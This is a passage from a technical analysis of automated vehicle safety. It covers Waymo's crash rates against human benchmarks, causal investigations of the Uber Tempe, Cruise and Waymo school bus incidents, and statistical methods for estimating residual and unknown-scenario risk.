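| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The figures include crashes that other road users caused. The first row is the least certain because Waymo had only about 3 crashes of that type, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Chance variation alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

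The reduction also varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles where the benchmark predicts 404, and it had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. It had 88 rear-end collisions instead of 169, a reduction of only 48%. A driverless car can avoid hitting the car ahead, but it has much less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. It found 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than the human benchmarks, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The newer figures are very similar, although the fleet has driven almost five times as far.

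Crash counts without mileage would mislead. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell.

### How researchers build the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers calculate their benchmark by dividing the number of passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles that such vehicles drove in the same counties, excluding freeways. They count vehicles because Waymo's own rate counts vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so a benchmark that counted crashes would make an automated fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

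The researchers then give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, usually dense areas with more crashes. They also raise the benchmark for injury crashes because about 32% of them go unreported to the police. Without that increase, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, they removed minor incidents from the automated vehicles' records instead of estimating how many crashes human drivers had not reported. They read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024, only 159 met this standard, even with doubtful cases included. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of these, over about 50 million miles.

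The automated vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Results for some types of crash are much less certain. The automated vehicles crashed with cyclists at 1.19 times the human rate, but this figure is based on three crashes, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69.

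The two studies differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. The IIHS study covers a different period and includes Oakland and other surrounding places, and it does not correct for unreported crashes or weight the busiest districts. The size of the reduction therefore depends a lot on the benchmark, but Waymo's injury rate seems to be lower with either one. Its current rate of 0.67 is still 55% below the IIHS benchmark for all cities, which is only 1.49.

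### Insurance claims and other operators

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison included only people driving recent models, so better brakes and driver assistance in new cars explain little of the difference.

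Crash results for one company's cars do not apply to another company's. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared two driverless fleets in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, while those of Cruise, which has since closed, crashed significantly more often.

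For most operators, researchers have crash reports but not enough mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, and explains that such counts cannot show how often these cars crash. Waymo's record is no evidence that a Tesla robotaxi is safe. The federal reports cover only American roads, so researchers cannot use them to judge Chinese fleets.

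*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it could include every operator that reports to NHTSA. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car hit the vehicle ahead 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. But a fleet with a reassuring mix of crashes could still crash ten times as often as human drivers, so this method cannot replace mileage data.

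### Is the comparison fair?

Critics object that Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive. Weighting by area only partly answers this. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the weighting does not adjust for time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, which does not suggest that Waymo avoids driving at night. However, almost half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% for human drivers. If Waymo also does more of its driving on such roads than humans do, lower speeds may explain part of the reduction in injuries.

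Selective deployment also limits what the figures cover. The benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California regulators took Waymo's cars off freeways in November 2026 as an "imminent hazard" after repeated incidents in construction zones. This is consistent with the low crash rate on city streets, which provides no evidence about freeways.

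Waymo's employees wrote the peer-reviewed study and built the benchmark, so they could have made many small choices in the company's favour. Waymo replies that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is stronger evidence against such bias because its researchers used their own method and reached a similar conclusion. It isn't fully independent, since the mileage comes from Waymo, and Teoh and Kidd had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. But Waymo would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as the benchmark.

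Operators also write the crash reports in their own words. Jang used a language model to classify the reports and checked the results against separate data on where the vehicles touched. According to those data, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them from the text. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but they face the same problem when they judge crashes from these reports. Injuries and airbag deployments are more reliable measures because operators have to record them in separate fields.

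Driverless cars often have nobody inside. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Among crashes above a certain severity, Jang found that someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, their share rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This is a good answer for the crash rate, but a city measuring risk per passenger trip should still include the empty miles, because they expose other road users to risk too.

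The crash rate measures the whole service, including the remote staff who can advise the cars in confusing situations. Some critics argue that this advice means the cars are not really driverless, but that hardly matters for the crash rate. However, the result might not hold if Waymo changed how many cars each person looks after. This is hard to investigate because NHTSA's data do not distinguish between remote staff who give advice and those who steer.

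The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo argues that this benchmark shows what happens when its cars replace the driving that people actually do. Teoh and colleagues accept the benchmark but caution that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe". A regulator that requires automated vehicles to match a careful and competent driver sets a higher standard than the one these studies use.

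Waymo's figures also combine many software versions. Waymo points out that most of the miles are recent and that researchers often pool versions in studies of other safety technology. The average could still hide a bad update. The fleet drives millions of miles a week, so a large rise in injury crashes would show up within weeks. Serious crashes happen only about once in 90 million miles, so a rise in those could go unnoticed for much longer.

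### Fatal crashes

Waymo does not yet compare fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. It includes them in the category of serious injury or worse. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of any automated vehicle in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. Human drivers would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance, so Waymo's record is very little evidence of a lower fatal crash rate.

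Waymo's total mileage has since come close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. But their calculation requires that nobody died and the car did not change over those miles, and it uses the national death rate, which includes freeways and country roads.

The large drop in serious injuries is a reason to expect fewer deaths as well, if serious crashes of driverless cars are about as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers. Waymo also cites a study in which it simulated its software in past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Human driving caused all of those crashes, so the study left out failures that only an ADS would have.

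### Why disengagement counts are a poor measure

Companies usually test automated vehicles on the road with a trained driver behind the wheel before they remove the driver. A disengagement occurs when the driver takes over or the system hands back control. California requires companies to report disengagements, and they are much more common than crashes, so they may seem useful as an early measure of safety.

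Zhao and colleagues warn against this because the number of disengagements also depends on the supervisor. A nervous supervisor may take over when nothing is wrong, while an inattentive one may miss a real danger that passes without harm. Two companies could therefore test identical cars and report very different rates. Supervisors may also pay less attention as the system improves, so disengagements could fall partly because people overlook more dangers. A company can also lower the number by telling its supervisors to intervene less.

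Even a real downward trend does not show that the current version is safe, because the latest update may have broken the trend. Individual disengagements can reveal faults before they cause a crash. Zhao and colleagues consider disengagement counts useful for planning tests, but they do not regard the disengagement rate as a safety indicator.

### What road records add, and when

A crash rate combines exposure, failures and harm in one figure, whereas engineers who work from scenario tests have to estimate each separately. Unlike any scenario catalogue, it also reflects hazards that nobody listed, in proportion to how often they cause crashes, and how other people actually react to the car.

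However, the crash rate does not show what caused the crashes, and it does not reflect hazards that have not yet caused one. If a kind of crash has never occurred in 271.3 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a much larger fleet would have such crashes regularly.

This evidence also becomes available only after people have been exposed to the risk. Waymo's cars were involved in about 183 injury crashes over the miles they drove. If they had been no better than the human benchmark, there would have been about 1,024, and people on those streets would have been injured in the process of finding that out. In San Francisco, Cruise's high crash rate became apparent only after its cars had driven hundreds of thousands of miles without a driver.

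Companies can limit the harm by restricting how much their fleets drive at first. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which a fleet may drive only as much as its record of safe driving justifies, and may drive more as that record grows. This exposes fewer people at first, but the justification for the first driverless miles still depends entirely on evidence from before deployment.

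## What investigations of single failures show

Investigators examine individual crashes to find out what led to them, which a crash rate does not show. They use recordings, design documents and interviews. A single case can expose a weakness that crash statistics might take years to reveal.

### The counterfactual test

To test a suspected cause, investigators ask whether the crash would still have happened if that factor alone had been different. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, and the car's logs show that the brakes responded half a second late. If the car stops in time in a simulation of the same event with normal brakes, the delay was a cause. This test concerns a single past crash, whereas a causal model estimates the effect of late braking across many situations.

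The but-for test fails when two causes were each sufficient to produce the crash. Suppose the sensors missed a pedestrian, and the planner also had a fault that would have made it ignore her. Repairing either one alone would not have prevented the crash, so neither fault counts as a cause under the test, even though the car would have stopped if both had worked. Investigators can avoid this mistake by changing factors in combination as well as one at a time, but ten suspected factors already make 45 pairs to test.

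The test can also identify too many causes. The crash would not have happened if the van had been parked elsewhere or the pedestrian had stayed at home. Investigators have to pick the factors that somebody could reasonably have changed, and people with different interests may pick different ones.

### Tools that look for causes in recordings

Test programs can produce hundreds of simulated crashes, too many for engineers to replay by hand. In *ACAV*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that searches recordings of the crashes for causes. The tool first cuts out stretches in which nothing relevant was near the car. This removed 62% of the frames and kept 94% of the safety-critical ones.

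ACAV then compares what the car planned at each suspicious moment with what the other road users did later in the recording. If the plan looked safe only because the software mispredicted another vehicle's path, ACAV reports a prediction error. If the prediction was right but the plan still led to a collision, it reports a planning error. If the plan was safe but the car did not follow it, ACAV reports a loss of control, such as a skid.

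The researchers ran ACAV on 110 simulated crashes of the Apollo driving software and found causal events in 103. The other seven were minor scrapes. However, ACAV reported a loss of control in all 103, because every crash took place in simulated rain or snow. Those reports may be correct, but they do not help engineers tell one crash from another.

To measure ACAV's accuracy on crashes with a known cause, the researchers planted eight faults in Apollo and collected 1,206 crashes. ACAV identified the planted fault as the main cause in 88% of them. It did better with prediction faults (96%) than with planning faults (86%), which often set off several related errors at once. The researchers counted an error as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others, although a brief error can be the main cause.

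ACAV finds errors that came before a crash, but it does not rerun the event or test whether the crash would have happened without them.

A tool from the University of California, Irvine does run that test. The tool, described in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024), replaces components with idealised versions, which is possible because a simulator can supply perfect information. Engineers cannot just remove a component to see what changes, because the car could no longer drive.

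In *Demo*, Wan, Huai and colleagues describe a car that stopped permanently because of two stationary obstacles beside the road. When they idealised every component except the planner, the car still stopped, so they concluded that the planner was the cause. Idealising all but one component also works when two components could each have caused the failure, because each will cause it again when everything else is ideal. It would miss a failure that occurs only if both components are flawed, but engineers can find that kind by idealising one component at a time.

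On a benchmark of real bugs and planted faults, the tool always identified the right component, and it identified the right message from that component in more than 98% of cases. However, these failures were already in a simulator. To analyze a crash on a real street, engineers would first have to reconstruct it in simulation, and any error in the reconstruction could change what the tool identifies as the cause.

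Two later programs, Causal-Fuzzer (2025) and CounterScene (2026), use similar reasoning to generate new failures in simulation. In the official investigations of serious crashes, people did most of the causal analysis and used simulation as one of their tools.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian the software kept reclassifying

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with a human operator supervising it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

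| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, when it is too late to steer around her |
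| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not infer that she was crossing the road. It treated objects in the "other" class as stationary. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

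Two design rules then stopped the car from braking hard. The software suppressed braking for one second after detecting an emergency, in case the detection was a false alarm. It also never braked hard if that would make a collision less severe but not prevent it. Either rule alone was enough to stop the car from braking hard in time. Without the one-second delay, the software would still not have braked hard 1.2 seconds before impact, because it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Without the second rule, the delay would still have suppressed braking until 0.2 seconds before impact. An investigator who removed one rule at a time would therefore have concluded that neither mattered much.

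Removing both would have helped only a little, because the software could increase its braking only slowly. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact speed of 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 mph, or just over 20 mph with the faster build-up of braking that Uber later allowed.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement with that braking on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph before impact in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal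 sensors.

A hazard analysis could easily have identified this scenario. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and Uber trained them on a closed course with jaywalking dummies, but its software was not designed to anticipate jaywalkers. Accident records would have been less useful, since ten years of records for that stretch of road listed no pedestrian injuries. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but those drives did not test this scenario.

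Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it and considered that pedestrians might jaywalk. It removed both braking rules, left Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian. This check was necessary but weak, because the engineers knew which case the software had to pass. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is little evidence about false alarms on the 45 mph road in Tempe.

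### San Francisco, 2023: a safety manoeuvre that caused harm

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian crossing against the signal walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the first impact, ran over her and stopped. It then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet as it pulled over.

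Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted analysis, which it had commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent, of a crash in which one of its automated vehicles hit a pedestrian and then dragged her. The impact and the dragging had different causes, so they need separate tests.

The Cruise car would not have hit the pedestrian if the Nissan had not hit her first. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this "narrowly true" but incomplete. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), he points out that the car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The software was also tracking her and the Nissan but did not detect that they might collide.

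Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her completely if it had begun to brake when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. It sent the brake command 0.25 seconds before contact. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. Such a driver would need 2 to 3 seconds to react to the Nissan's collision and at least 1.1 more to stop, a minimum of 3.1 seconds when only 2.9 were available. The margin is only 0.2 seconds, and a computer should not need two seconds to react. The car's late response was a cause of the collision if the comparison is with braking as soon as she landed in its lane, but not if it is with a reasonable human driver.

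Two errors led the car to drag the pedestrian. First, the software wrongly concluded that the pedestrian had hit the side of the car. After a side impact, the car was designed to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map led the software to reject the position as a place to stop. Exponent calls the misjudged impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. The but-for test does not support that ranking, because the car would probably have stayed where it was if either error had been absent. In Tempe, by contrast, either of the two braking rules was enough on its own.

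As Koopman notes, the case involves functional insufficiencies; no part had failed. The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, and in doing so injured the pedestrian further. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software did not track them.

Cruise staff described the need to track a pedestrian in such a collision as an "insane hypothetical", according to Koopman. The dangerous part of the scenario is a car that moves off with someone underneath, which is much easier to foresee than another car throwing a pedestrian into the lane, something few analysts would think of. An analyst using STPA could identify the danger just by asking when a command to pull over after a collision would be unsafe. The Tempe crash had also provided a precedent, because the impact pushed the pedestrian under the Volvo, which carried her along. The reports Cruise commissioned excluded its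 safety engineering practices, so they are a poor guide to what the company had tested.

Cruise updated its software and filed a recall in November 2023. It paused all its driving after the crash and has since closed, so there is little road data to show whether the fix worked.

The case also shows how much outsiders depend on the operator for the facts. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise's lawyers found that staff had played, or tried to play, a video showing the dragging but had not mentioned it aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

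### Waymo cars near schools, 2025 and 2026

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side while students were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation in October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It had only one incident on file, but because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, it judged it very likely that there had been others.

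Officials in Texas then reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). On 10 December 2025, Waymo told NHTSA it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The passes continued, and by January the Austin school district had counted about two dozen, none involving a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

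The NTSB's preliminary findings on one of these later incidents, published in March as *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describe a cause outside the software. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for an oncoming bus, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

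If the assistant had answered "Yes", the car would presumably have waited. But the assistant was not the only cause, because Waymo also chose to let one person's answer override a correct stop. The earlier passes may have had other causes. A car can drive past a bus because it misreads the signals, decides too early that the bus has finished, or receives wrong advice from a person. A software update that prevents one of these errors might not prevent the others.

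Any hazard analysis should have included a stopped school bus, because state law governs what drivers must do when they encounter one. In 2018, Uber's operators could already record events such as a stopped school bus on their tablets. NHTSA's investigation covers how Waymo designed its system to comply with school bus laws, so it may reveal what the company had tested.

A US recall of this kind is a manufacturer's formal notice that its vehicles have a safety problem and that it will provide a remedy. It is good evidence that the problem was real and may affect every vehicle with the same software, but much weaker evidence that the remedy works. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another illegal pass of a school bus on 25 March 2026, more than three months after the recall. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo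 School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 at the earliest.

Another Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026, and NHTSA opened a separate investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The child had minor injuries, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, and NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school. To answer that, investigators have to examine the car's approach as well as the moments after the child became visible. They have to estimate what would have happened if the car had approached more slowly, and decide what speed a careful driver would have chosen.

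### From a single case to new tests

A well-investigated case can prove that a causal path exists. The San Francisco case showed that pulling over after a collision is not always safer than staying put. If an investigation finds a combination of causes that is missing from the fault tree, the analysts need to add a branch for it and estimate its probability.

The case does not give that probability. When NHTSA opened its school bus file, it knew of one incident in a fleet that had driven more than 100 million miles. A single incident over that distance would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 per 100 million miles, and reports from Texas soon showed that there had been others. Even the full count does not give the share of encounters that went wrong, because nobody has published how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars waited for.

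Investigated cases are also a biased sample. Agencies investigate events that injure somebody or attract attention, and they need a recording. The Austin bus on 12 January had external cameras, including some that film cars passing its stop arms. In a district without such cameras, the same behaviour could easily go unreported. It would not appear in a crash rate either, because the cars hit nobody. Waymo's chief safety officer says its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. Five other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January, so human drivers set a low standard, but testing his claim would require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each encounter school buses.

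Engineers can still learn a lot from a case by turning it into test scenarios. They can start by replaying the original event, but a car can pass that test and still have the same weakness. Volvo's 20 simulations of the Tempe crash varied the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle. A broader set would also vary the cause of the software's confusion, for example by using people pushing prams or carrying large boxes to make its classification keep changing. For the San Francisco crash, the tests should include any collision that leaves a person under the car, whoever caused it.

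A test based on the school bus incident of 12 January must have the remote assistant deliberately give the wrong answer, because the car had stopped correctly by itself that morning. The car passes if it stays where it is until the bus withdraws its stop arms.

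## Adding up the residual risk, including scenarios nobody thought of

A passed test or an investigated crash provides evidence about one kind of situation. To decide whether a car can drive without a human, engineers need to know how often it will hurt people across all the situations it meets. They can divide traffic into classes of scenario, such as cut-ins and hidden pedestrians, and add up the risk:

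risk = Σ (exposure × probability of failure × severity) + risk from classes missing from the list

The sum covers all the listed classes. A failure is hazardous behaviour by the ADS, and severity here is the chance that a failure injures or kills somebody. The last term is the hardest to estimate.

### A worked example

Suppose a car passes 3,000 independent tests of the hidden-pedestrian scenario. The 3/*n* rule for failure-free records lets engineers claim with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such encounters. If the car meets the scenario once per 1,000 km, the upper limit is one failure per million km. About one person dies for every 148 million km driven on American roads, so this limit is about 150 times the death rate with human drivers.

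Accounting for severity lowers the figure. If one failure in ten leads to a collision and one in twenty of those collisions is fatal, the limit becomes one death per 200 million km. That is slightly lower than the rate for human drivers, but it covers only one class of scenario, while the human rate covers all of them.

Adding up such limits for many classes is too pessimistic. Suppose there are 100 equally common classes, and the car passes 3,000 tests of each. The separate limits add up to 100 failures per million km. But a car whose failure probability was at the limit in every class would almost certainly have failed some of the 300,000 tests. The chance of passing them all is about e<sup>−3,000 × *s*</sup>, where *s* is the sum of the 100 failure probabilities. This chance falls to 5% when *s* is 1 in 1,000, so the limit for all 100 classes together is one failure per million km, the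 same as for one class. If some classes are more common than others, engineers get the lowest limit by dividing the tests in proportion to how often each class occurs.

All these limits hold only if the tests within each class are a random sample of the situations the car would meet on the road. Suppose it rains in 1 of every 100 encounters with a hidden pedestrian, and the car always fails in rain. Its true failure probability is at least 1 in 100, ten times the supposed limit, yet it could pass all 3,000 tests on a dry track.

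### Estimating the factors from driving data

de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, show how to estimate each factor with less reliance on expert ratings. Their example is adaptive cruise control with a simulated human driver as backup, which is not an ADS, but the calculation is the same.

They used 63 hours of recordings from 20 people who drove a 50 km route six times each. To estimate exposure, they counted how often three classes of scenario occurred. They then fitted a probability distribution to the speeds, gaps and decelerations in each class and drew 10,000 cases from it to simulate. They used the 200 cases that came closest to a collision to guide a second round of simulations with importance sampling. They converted the speed of each simulated collision into a probability of moderate or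 worse injury, using a formula fitted to 1,406 real rear-end crashes.

The last column of the table multiplies their exposure by their injury probability without a backup driver.

| Class | Occurrences per hour | Injuries per million hours, with backup driver | Injuries per million hours, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 20.6 | 5.7 | 231 |
| Another car cuts in | 4.7 | 17.5 | about 18 |
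| Approaching a slower car | 4.6 | 0.0008 | 98 |

With the backup driver, cut-ins account for three quarters of the total. Without one, the total is about 15 times as high, and two thirds of it comes from braking by cars ahead. A company that ranked dangers by its experience with driver assistance could therefore focus on the wrong class of danger when it removed the driver.

Each factor has its own error. For the braking class with a backup driver, the standard error was 46% of the estimated injury probability, which reflects only random variation between simulations. Exposure is uncertain too. Engineers often assume that scenarios occur at a constant average rate, but the recordings clearly contradicted this, probably because the rate depends on the road, the driver and the time of day. The drivers also covered only one route, in daylight and good weather.

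When errors are independent, their percentages combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares. Errors of 20% in exposure, 50% in failure probability and 30% in severity give an error of about 62% in the result. If the true values all exceed the estimates by those percentages for a common reason, the errors multiply, and the true risk is about 2.3 times the estimate. Random errors also partly cancel out across classes, but a simulator with unrealistically good brakes makes every class look safer.

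Each triggering condition needs its own exposure figure. In the simulations, limiting the car's braking to 3 m/s² made the braking class about 50 times as risky. If brakes were that weak in 2% of such encounters, the risk of the class would double. De Gelder and colleagues caution that treating such a condition as independent of the scenario may be hard to justify. Rain, for example, can make the road slippery and also change how people drive.

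Classes can also overlap. A car that cuts in and then brakes belongs to two of them, so simple addition counts its risk twice. This overestimates the total risk, which is safer than underestimating it by leaving out a class. De Gelder and colleagues call it an open question how many classes an assessment needs. They suggest starting from an existing list of 67 and expect a complex ODD to need more.

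### Has every type of scenario turned up?

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat finding every type of scenario as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many football stickers someone must buy at random to complete a set. They add an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability, then simulate how many scenarios a fleet has to record before every type has turned up.

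To be 95% sure of catching a type that makes up 1 in 1,000 scenarios, the fleet needs to record about 3,000 scenarios. For a type that makes up 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. If it has recorded that many and found no new type, Hauer and colleagues consider the list of types complete down to that probability. But a 1-in-10,000 type is not very rare. The three classes in the Dutch recordings alone occurred about 30 times an hour, and at that pace such a type would occur about every 330 hours.

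The number of scenarios needed also depends on how finely engineers divide them into categories. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to sort drone recordings of German motorways into categories. To catch a new type with a probability of 1 in 1,000, they needed 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories and 29,986 with 128. They see this as contradicting Hauer and colleagues, who had found that the number of types hardly mattered. Both results can hold if the number of scenarios needed depends on the rarest known type, because the collector has to find that one too. In one of Hauer and colleagues' examples, a list of only 30 city types needed 46,007 recordings because some types were very rare.

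A team could therefore make its data look complete by using broad categories. Roßberg and colleagues warn that too few categories would group dissimilar scenarios together. Their network also assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category, so it would not flag a new type. It uses only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so it cannot detect a new type that differs only in weather or light.

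Another check is to look for parts of the recordings that no category describes. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes between whether the collected scenarios cover the ODD and whether they cover everything relevant in the driving data. If the ODD includes fog but the fleet never drove in it, the scenarios can cover the data well and still leave a gap in the ODD.

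### Estimating the probability of something new

Even if every single missing type is rare, together they may be common. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, addresses their combined probability:

probability that the next event is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of events

If a fleet has recorded 1,000 events and 20 types have occurred only once, about 2% of future events will be of a type it has not seen. This estimate comes from removing each event in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 999. The type is missing for exactly 20 of the 1,000 events, so 2% of them would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

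Suppose that 1,000 rare types each make up 1 in 100,000 events. In 3,000 events, the fleet will meet about 30 of them, nearly all just once. A coupon-collector calculation would rightly suggest that no type as common as 1 in 1,000 is missing. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 1% of future events will still be of a new type, because about 970 of the rare types have yet to appear.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations that a machine-learning system has encountered, but too few times for engineers to judge its reliability. For example, if an automated vehicle handles a fallen power line safely once, that is weak evidence that it will do so again.

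Neither figure measures risk, since most new types of event are harmless. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, count only failures, and developers can define a failure as new if none of their existing fixes would prevent it. Developers often make the mistake of repeatedly checking a 95% limit and stopping testing as soon as it looks good enough. They will be wrong more than 5% of the time, because they are likely to stop when the results are good by chance. Li and colleagues derive a limit that remains valid however often developers check it.

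The method was tested on records of AI coding agents, not on cars. Its basic version requires independent tests drawn from the conditions of actual use, and an extension allows for known differences between the tests and actual use. To apply the extension to a car, a team would have to know how its tests differ from the road, including in conditions it may never have recorded.

### When rare surprises dominate

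Philip Koopman argues that finding and fixing problems may barely improve safety if there are enough different rare problems. In a set of slides, he imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles (Koopman, 2018). Its makers test it for a billion miles and fix everything they find.

| | 100 types of surprise | 100,000 types of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Each type occurs once every | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
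| Seen during testing | Each type about 10 times | About 1% of types |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | No known surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

In both cases, the makers see about 1,000 surprises. With 100,000 types of surprise, nearly all 1,000 are of different types, and fixing them removes only 1% of the risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards could then cost too much, even if all the evidence about known hazards suggests the car is safe.

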